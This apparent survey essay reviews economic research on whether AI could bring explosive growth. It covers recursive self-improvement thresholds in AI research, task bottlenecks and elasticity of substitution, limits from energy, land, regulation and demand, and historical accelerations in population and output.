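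If a project's tasks have to be done one after another and AI does half the work ten times as fast, the project finishes 1.8 times as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at the same tasks raises the project's speedup only to 2 times. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project finishes 5.3 times as fast. Jones calls the gain from better AI the "marginal returns to intelligence", and in this example those returns are small until AI can do more of the tasks.

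### What AI research itself needs

AI companies need more than researchers to improve their software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing hardware. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three numbers to have a product above 1:

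1. the returns to research on AI algorithms
2. the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
3. the increase in AI's capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that the returns to research are about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

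Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in AI capability has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. This matches reports from Anthropic's engineers that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. At that rate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But the effect per point has probably been rising, so an average over the whole period would understate its latest value.

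The comparison also depends on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that were right and research inputs still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. We can't yet tell from the data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

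Cunningham and colleagues discuss several inputs that could weaken the feedback as AI improves:

- **Human labour.** AI may help with some parts of research but not others, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. More AI labour then adds less and less.
- **Computing hardware for experiments.** Researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments and ideas are strong complements, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting for results.
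- **Data.** Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms really comes from better data. If so, automated researchers would need to obtain or create more of it. Other evidence suggests that better algorithms allow models to learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

Computing hardware for training could also matter, because many past improvements in algorithms worked mainly on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation multiplied by either itself or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. Once the algorithms are good enough for the available chips, improving them further does not raise capability until there are more chips. They also give a reason for optimism about software. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because computing power was growing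 so quickly. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed number of chips.

Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose an AI system relies on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computation that process uses to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient.

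Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research wouldn't necessarily bring explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise output. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but slowly at much of the work in the wider economy. Aghion and colleagues argue that if physical work remains essential, even unlimited improvement at cognitive tasks may have only a modest direct effect on output. In that case, output would explode only if AI could also keep improving physical technology.

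### Why AI needs to become both more capable and more efficient

The standard idea equation adds all research effort together, so enough weak researchers can replace a very good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this is implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

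The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks, and how well, with a given amount of computation. The paper holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed.

Better efficiency alone isn't sufficient, because the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit research. Better capability alone isn't sufficient either, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 can at most double its research effort, even if AI can do every task. AI progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of progress have returns above 1. This means that doubling cumulative research effort must more than double both the amount of AI labour the chips can supply (efficiency)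 and the maximum research effort that the remaining human tasks allow (capability).

The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability estimate relies on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take skilled people. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The 96 tasks used for that calculation may not represent AI research well, and the real work may include more very long projects. But even at the paper's lowest value for how quickly longer tasks become rarer, the capability returns are about 1.4 if nothing else changes.

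Efficiency is more likely to be the binding constraint. Its returns of 1.07 are close to the value of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software research, so both studies place software near the threshold. In 200,000 simulations with different input values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model may be wrong, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

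The model also leaves out the need for computing hardware to run experiments, which could prevent an acceleration. It counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that people always have to do some of the research, so it may leave out other routes to rapid progress.

The biggest source of uncertainty within the model is how quickly efficiency has improved. An estimate based on falling prices for running AI models would put the efficiency returns at 1.36, which is enough for AI progress to accelerate if capability keeps up. An estimate that counts only improvements that work equally well on small and large models would put the returns at about 0.1, and AI progress would slow down.

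## Growth theory: inputs that nothing else can replace

Tasks that only people can do limit the whole economy as well as research. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

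### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy made up of such tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1. If we leave out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

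where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Suppose there are two tasks and the economy does two units of each. Output is then 1. If machines can do the first task without limit, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2, the amount of the second task. Output can't rise further until the economy does more of the second task, which is now the weak link.

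Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved at their actual pace but had not taken over any new tasks. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call heroic.

Weak links also take a growing share of spending. The economist William Baumol noted in the 1960s that slowly improving industries can hold back the rest of the economy. Their products become relatively expensive, and people spend more of their income on them, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example with two industries, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. With σ at 0.5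 and spending evenly split at the start, output rises 1.98-fold. Construction then takes 99% of spending, and doubling the speed of writing from there would raise output by only 0.5%.

Growth rates follow the same pattern, because the economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by each industry's share of spending. Suppose writing output grows 20% a year and construction output grows 1%. The economy grows almost 10% in the first year. After 27 years, writing accounts for only 1% of spending and the economy's growth has fallen to about 1.2%, even though writing output still grows 20% a year.

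The economist Matt Clancy expects something similar from AI. In his Asterisk debate with Besiroglu, he says that some industries may well see explosive progress, but unless demand for their products grows dramatically, those products will become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP.

### How much unlimited automation would add

We can work out the most that automating any group of tasks could add to output. In a competitive market, a task's cost share is its own term in the formula, such as Y₁^((σ−1)/σ), divided by the sum of all the terms. Suppose machines make tasks with a combined cost share of s infinitely productive. Since σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks fall to zero. The other terms still add up to 1 − s of the original sum. Converting the sum back into output gives

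new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If software accounts for 2% of costs and σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software raises output by only 2%. Cognitive work is a much larger category. If it accounts for a third of costs, making it infinitely productive raises output by 19% with σ at 0.3, 50% with σ at 0.5 and 238% with σ at 0.75.

For a group of tasks this size, the formula's assumption of infinite productivity makes little difference. With σ at 0.5, making cognitive work ten times as productive raises output by 43%, and making it 100 times as productive raises output by 49%. As in research, most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

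The formula assumes that workers and machines keep doing the same tasks. If those that did the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones and do them equally well, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). Erdil and Besiroglu use this version, which has the same form as the limit on research effort given earlier. If 10% of tasks still need people and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold in total.

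The truth probably lies between the two versions. A programmer can retrain as a nurse, but this takes time, and a data centre can't become a hospital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

### Why a ceiling on output allows a burst of growth

These limits apply to the level of output, not to how fast output reaches that level. The table shows how much growth unlimited automation would add if its whole effect came within ten years.

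| Share of costs automated | σ | Rise in output if inputs stay put | Growth per year | Rise in output if inputs move | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 2% | 1.8-fold | 6% |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 4% | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 14% | 72-fold | 53% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20-fold | 35% | 400-fold | 82% |

Automating only cognitive work therefore doesn't bring a decade of explosive growth in any of the four cases. Automating tasks that account for 95% of costs does in three of them, even though the remaining tasks are a permanent bottleneck. In the fourth, output can rise only 3.6-fold, enough for just under five years of growth at 30% a year.

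Growth averaging 30% a year for ten years raises output almost 14-fold. With σ at 0.5, that requires automating tasks that account for 73% of costs if inputs can move freely, and 93% if they can't. With σ at 0.3, the figures are 84% and 99.8%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's most pessimistic example leaves a quarter of tasks to people and sets σ at one third. Output can still rise eightfold, which they say would be explosive if it took less than a decade. At 30% growth a year, it would take just under eight years. But they also say the same two values could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people can't trust AI to work unsupervised. Both claims can be true because the growth rate depends on how quickly machines take over the other three-quarters of the tasks.

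Explosive growth also requires enough machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. That hardware would have been too little for explosive growth even with software as good as a person. If machines never supply more than nine times as much work as people do now, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

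### If automation is slow

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth. If output takes 80 years to rise 10,000-fold, growth averages only 12% a year. Some tasks may need far more computation or data than others, and physical work could take especially long to automate.

They give two replies. The first is that the gap is unlikely to be so long. The largest plausible estimate they found is that full automation takes ten billion times as much training computation as AI needs to start noticeably affecting the economy. They think better hardware, better software and more spending would close even that gap in 30 or 40 years at most.

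The other reply is that the last tasks matter most. Suppose σ is 0.5, inputs can move between tasks, and machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year. Automating the first 1% raises output by 2%. Going from 50% to 51% raises it by 4%, going from 90% to 91% by 23%, and going from 95% to 96% by 56%. Growth is therefore slow for most of a century and then becomes explosive. Jones and Tonetti's projections have the same shape, with any explosion coming only when machines take over the last weak links.

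This second reply assumes that the pace of automation doesn't slow when only the hardest tasks are left. If machines instead take on 5% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at about 11% a year. For 30% growth, they would have to take on 12% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the ones before them.

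Clancy thinks history favours the slower path. Machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and the workers moved to other jobs, but US growth stayed at around 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to how firms work. Clancy's evidence shows that gradual automation doesn't produce explosive growth, and Besiroglu accepts this, but the evidence is much less informative about whether AI will automate work gradually.

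### Land, materials, energy and time

Some inputs might stay scarce even if machines could do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for accelerating growth, mentioned earlier, is an exponent of 0.68 on accumulable inputs. If σ is 1, that exponent is one minus the share of income that fixed factors receive. A 10% share gives an exponent of 0.9, and fixed factors could receive up to 32% without stopping growth from accelerating. Natural resources receive less than 5% today.

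This result fails under strong complementarity because the exponent is no longer constant. In the earlier example, where land starts with 5% of income and σ is 0.5, returns to the accumulable inputs fall from 0.95 to below 0.68 once those inputs have grown about ninefold. If output grew 30% a year, the economy would reach that point in about seven years. The threshold is therefore a good guide to whether growth can begin to accelerate but a poor guide to how long it can continue. Technology that gets more out of each hectare would delay the limit.

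People can increase the energy supply by building power stations, but possibly not fast enough for explosive growth. If σ between energy and all other inputs is near zero, output can grow only as fast as energy supply and energy efficiency together allow. With energy supply growing 5% a year, 30% annual output growth would require the energy used per unit of output to fall 19% every year.

The Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris, who says that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. The economy would reach that size in about a century at 3.5% annual growth, or in 13 years at 30%. Morris concludes that the economy would have to change profoundly, not that such growth is impossible.

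Besiroglu argues that a resource could block explosive growth if it meets three conditions. The economy must depend on it, substitutes must be hard to find even with advanced technology, and people must be unable to raise its supply by something like tenfold even with great effort. Clancy suggests rare earth metals as a candidate, and Besiroglu says he lacks the expertise to judge whether they qualify. These conditions make sense for sustained growth, but a resource that doesn't meet them could still cause delays while people look for substitutes or open new mines.

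Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck from history alone. Growth has accelerated about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, limited population growth. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. A rate calculated from a single case is unreliable, and they settle on a considerably lower figure because existing estimates put returns to scale well above the 0.68 threshold, and because a fast-growing stock of machine workers could bring explosive growth for some time even if fixed factors later slowed it. They also calculate that known limits on land and energy leave room for output to grow about 100-fold.

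Time may be the hardest input to replace. Clancy points out that crops take a season to grow, diseases take time to progress in a drug trial, and an AI learning a job from experience may have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice. Besiroglu thinks researchers could get around many such delays. They could design more informative experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, or launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Launching so many would waste a lot of rockets, but a much richer economy could afford it. But running tests in parallel doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last.

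### Whether bottlenecks loosen over time

σ need not stay constant. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while machines took over tasks with 95% of costs, the ceiling on output would rise from 3.6 to 20 times the starting level, with inputs staying put. Above 1, there would be no ceiling.

One way around a bottleneck is to automate it. As other goods become cheap, the price of whatever still requires human labour rises, so firms have more reason to work on automating it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can shift a task from people to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. The economy can therefore become better at replacing labour with capital even if the σ between tasks stays low.

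Clancy objects that this incentive isn't new. Wages and research spending rose greatly over the twentieth century, which gave companies a strong reason to automate the remaining jobs, yet growth didn't speed up. Besiroglu replies that automation used to depend mainly on human ingenuity, whereas AI developers can achieve much of it by buying more computing power. This difference matters, but only for tasks that more computing power helps with.

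New goods are less certain to help. If people value variety, new products raise output. But Jones and Tonetti point out that if every task is essential, adding one can reduce output. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, adding an eleventh would lower output by 17%, because the same workers and machines would be spread over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

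New goods ease a bottleneck when they replace something that required human labor. Recorded music lets millions of people listen without hiring a musician. But people still go to concerts, so recordings and live music are not perfect substitutes (σ between them is finite).

### Preference for human service

People may want a human to provide some services, however good the machines are. Chess programs play better than any person, but spectators still pay to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu mention therapists and teachers as other possible examples. Better AI can't remove this kind of bottleneck, because customers want the work done by a person.

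Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless consider the preference for human providers very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would insist on humans for 5–10% of today's tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between goods (σ) is about 0.7. Output could then rise 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold before the preference stopped further growth. If σ were one third, the range would be 32-fold to 89-fold. Both ranges assume that displaced workers can move into the tasks for which people still insist on humans.

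They add that machines, weapons and energy use could still grow explosively even if consumers' tastes held back GDP growth. That would matter a great deal, but it would not be explosive growth in output.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of AI, or prohibit its use for particular tasks. The two would work differently.

Limits on training would have to be close to global and last for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this is feasible, because the rewards for breaking the rules would be enormous and training a given AI system gets cheaper every year. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They also describe how Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the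 laws.

Rules about particular tasks are easier to enforce, and many already exist. Clancy lists licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers, planning permission for buildings, and clinical trials for new drugs. He expects governments to update these rules slowly. Until they do, each protected task could be a weak link. Britain's failure to stop the export of its machines is weak evidence about such rules, because a country can decide who may practise medicine within its borders without other countries' cooperation.

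A country that restricts automation would have to accept falling behind those that don't. Suppose one country with a tenth of world output allows full automation and grows 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 2%. World output grows less than 5% in the first year, but after ten years that country produces more than half of it, and world growth is nearly 18%. If the permissive country could get enough land, energy and materials, national restrictions elsewhere would only delay explosive growth in world output.

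### Whether anyone would buy the output

Most growth models assume that someone buys everything the economy can produce. Imas drops this assumption in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food a day, but the owners buy only 200.

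In his numerical example, workers initially receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. People also buy 38 units of goods regardless of their income, and total output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The cheaper goods raise the fixed purchases only to 40 units, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52.

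Output can fall without a collapse in labour's income. With fixed purchases still at 40, it falls as soon as labour's share drops below 57%. The result depends much more on whether anyone invests the owners' savings, because this version of the model assumes that nobody does.

Imas also considers a version with investment. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen, output drops to about 37. Many models of explosive growth also require investment on that scale. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, for example, households save 56% of output. The same level of saving can lead to a slump or to explosive growth, depending on whether firms think it is worth building more machines.

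The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output going into investment and shrinks the consumer market that has to pay for AI innovation. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the paper's model to describe how growth could stall. In this scenario, firms foresee the smaller market and decide that automating the next task won't be profitable, so productivity stops rising even though the technology could go further.

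Firms may also keep automating at the same pace even as automation weakens demand. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm that automates keeps all of the cost savings, but the lost wages reduce sales for every firm. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and more productive AI makes the problem worse.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. The transition is likely to be gradual, and rich people have always found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska does with its oil fund. These are good reasons to doubt that output would fall, but weaker reasons to expect growth of 30% a year, because demand would have to keep up with production that doubles every 2.6 years.

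### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that would all have to hold for AI to bring double-digit growth within 10–15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. The models above suggest that some of these assumptions matter at any date, while others matter mainly because 10–15 years is a short time.

| Assumption | Necessary for growth of 30% at any date? | Necessary within 10–15 years? |
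|---|---|---|
| Fast automation of the whole economy | It has to be broad, but need not be fast if machines eventually do everything | Yes, both fast and broad |
| Spending stays high on what machines produce | Yes, for growth to last | Partly; a burst is possible if people keep a small share of tasks |
| People buy the output and firms invest to produce it | Yes | Yes, with less time for governments to support demand |
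| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value | Only if the losses would be large and repeated | Only if the losses would be very large |
| AI automates research and technology explodes | No, if machine workers are cheap enough | Probably |

The second assumption covers several of the bottlenecks in this section. Moll and Imas include in it messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. With σ below 1, a permanent bottleneck of any of these kinds would eventually stop explosive growth, but not necessarily within 15 years.

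Cyberattacks alone would have to do enormous damage to prevent explosive growth. An economy growing 30% a year that lost 30% of its output would recover in about 16 months. But Charles Jones points out that weak links make such losses more likely, because damage to one link can greatly reduce total output. If a task that accounts for 5% of costs lost 90% of its output and σ were 0.5, total output would fall by 31%.

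Explosive technology isn't strictly necessary, because cheap enough machine workers could bring 30% growth without it. In the earlier example, they cost $12,000 each and 20% of output was invested. But machines can't yet do every job at that price, and it is hard to see how they could within 15 years, especially physical jobs, unless AI speeds up research considerably.

A list of assumptions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of holding, would all hold only 17% of the time, but these five aren't independent. For example, AI that greatly speeds up research would also make fast automation more likely.

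Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. They give five of them, including regulation, fixed factors and slow automation, a 10–33% chance each of preventing it, and the other four a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, probabilities near the middle of those ranges would leave only about a 27% chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about even this century, assuming AI can do most or all economic tasks, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Several depend on a low σ, and all would be weaker if very capable AI proved good at getting around bottlenecks.

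## The historical record: population, energy and capital in past accelerations

Growth has sped up before, so we can look at past accelerations for the inputs that mattered. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, from 4 million people living on about $400 a year each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. The earliest doublings of output probably took thousands of years, while the latest took 19 years.

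### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration by a loop between people and ideas. Output in his model is

Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

where A is technology, P is population and T is land, which is fixed. Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above a subsistence level, until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer people. With α at 2/3, technology that is 1% better eventually supports 3% more people.

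He also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use the invention, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Together, these assumptions make population's growth rate proportional to its size. If 100 million people take 1,000 years to double, 200 million take about 500 years and 400 million about 250. Because each doubling takes about half as long as the last, growth of this kind ends in a finite-time singularity.

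Kremer's population estimates roughly fit this pattern until the 1960s.

| Date | World population (millions) | Yearly growth over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across his whole series, each extra billion people went with population growth about half a percentage point faster.

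The table alone can't show that more people caused more ideas, because technology might have sped up for some other reason and population followed. Kremer replies that this explanation would require φ to be about 4 in the idea equation given earlier, so technology's growth rate would rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise that much.

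Kremer also uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this exact order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

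Those odds assume that size was the only relevant difference between the regions. Jared Diamond has argued that the Old World also had far more plants and animals worth domesticating. Kremer's model, when fitted to the Old World, predicts only about a sixth of the population density he reports for the Americas. The comparison supports an effect of population on technology but is little help in estimating its size.

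### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration in population had to end. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology improves faster, births can't keep up and income per person rises. Poor families have more surviving children as they grow richer, but at higher incomes families have fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable. Demographers call this move to smaller families the demographic transition.

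In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the trend in world population, apparently as a joke, to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. On 13 November 2026, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models in which ideas get harder to find fit both the acceleration in growth before about 1880, when more output led to more people, and the lack of acceleration since. People could still accumulate capital and technology after the demographic transition, as Davidson notes in his longer report, yet growth in the leading economies did not speed up. This suggests that these two inputs were not sufficient for acceleration once the labour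 supply stopped responding to output.

But this is a single episode, and the theory doesn't fit all of it. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If population growth drives technology, something else must have made up for the decline. Possible explanations include a rising share of people working in research and a growing number of researchers in other countries.

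### One accelerating curve or a few jumps

Roodman tests whether a single equation can describe the whole record. In his model, the growth rate of output, Y, is proportional to Y^B, plus a small constant and random shocks such as plagues. Growth tends to accelerate towards a singularity if B is above zero, and is steady apart from the shocks if B is zero. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The 2047 singularity mentioned earlier is this model's median date, and Davidson calculates a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043 under the same model.

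The fitted model follows the long-run record closely but fits the last two centuries less well. When Roodman fits it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high, even given the data before those dates, but output since 1990 is surprisingly low. The smooth curve in which output reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 9% a year today, roughly three times the actual rate.

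Roodman thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, but he doesn't forecast infinite output. In a version of the model with several inputs, a fixed stock of natural resources with an exponent of 0.1 doesn't prevent the explosion. But if production uses up the resources, output begins to explode and then collapses to zero.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same history as three periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. His data come mainly from DeLong (1998), who estimated world output from population figures. The growth rates in the table follow from Hanson's doubling times.

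| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% |

World output has never grown 12% a year. Hanson explained this by arguing that industry complements farming, so the change from farming to industry is slow and was still under way when he wrote. In the quarter-century since, world growth has not moved towards 12%.

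If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, output would double every one to two weeks. That extrapolation rests on three jumps, and Hanson gets the third by counting the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting populations. His preferred model gives two possible dates for the next jump, 1976 and 1996, both before he revised the paper in 2000.

Hanson's paper more usefully suggests that a new mode grows fast inside the old economy long before it affects total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If he is right, a small sector that can sustain explosive growth might be visible years before it shows up in GDP.

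Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to support a long accelerating trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fits a curve like Roodman's to population before 1700, he gets a range for the exponent of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

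Garfinkel also points out that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if its parameters come from modern data. In the model, growth accelerates only if the exponent on people and the returns to research add up to more than 1. The values used earlier, 2/3 and 0.32, add up to 0.99.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that bad data should make people less certain but don't favour jumps. Population grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but Kremer's figures imply about 40-fold. Christiano accepts that the comparison is fragile. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500, because the estimate for the year 1 is too low, the same calculation gives 100-fold, which is much closer. But growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and a model with three separate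 growth rates has more parameters to adjust.

In his reply, Roodman says the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1 as in Kremer's simplest model. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, which may all be in the past. But he doesn't think this makes a singularity less likely, because a series of jumps like Hanson's, each larger than the last and arriving after a shorter wait, would also lead to one. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls steady acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the historical data.

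Studies of productivity give some support to the view that growth accelerated in jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also find that this pattern fits better than constant percentage growth. Under this pattern, the percentage growth rate falls slowly between jumps.

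We can't tell from population estimates from before 1500 whether Kremer's loop explains the whole record or growth jumped. If the loop explains it all, people and ideas may be the only inputs that mattered. If growth jumped, each jump may have depended on something new, and fossil energy is the leading candidate for the Industrial Revolution.

### Energy in the Industrial Revolution

Energy capture is all the energy people take from their surroundings: food and animal feed, fuel for heat and machines, and the energy that goes into materials such as timber and metal. Ian Morris estimates it for the most developed part of the Western world in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013).

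| Date | Energy capture per person per day (kilocalories) |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 |
| 1500 | 27,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

Energy capture per person rose by less than a quarter in the 1,800 years after 1 CE, then sixfold in the next 200. The early figures are rough guesses, but the contrast is too large to be explained by errors in them. Income per person in the leading Western economies rose more than tenfold in the later period, so output per unit of energy also rose.

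The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that coal removed a limit on energy set by land, a fixed factor. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals or firewood. An acre of woodland grows about as much fuel in a year as a ton of coal contains. By 1850, replacing Britain's coal with wood would have required more land than all of England and Wales.

The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises prices. In Garfinkel's summary of his account, trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. That gave English firms a reason to develop machines that burned coal and saved labour, which would have lost money elsewhere. Coal and high wages are both necessary in this account.

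Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, add energy to Solow's growth model. They combine capital and labour into a single input and use 200 years of Swedish data to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between that input and energy, which they find is below 1. Scarce energy can therefore limit output however much capital people build, but when energy is abundant the economy behaves as it does in Solow's model.

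Suppose σ is 0.5 and energy starts with 40% of costs. If capital and labour grow tenfold but energy doesn't grow, output rises only 2.2-fold, and it can't rise more than 2.5-fold however much they grow. Doubling energy alone would raise output by 25% at the starting share, but by only 5% once energy's share has fallen to 10%. This matches Stern and Kander's finding that energy contributed most to Swedish growth before about 1950, and that technology that made labour more productive mattered more afterwards.

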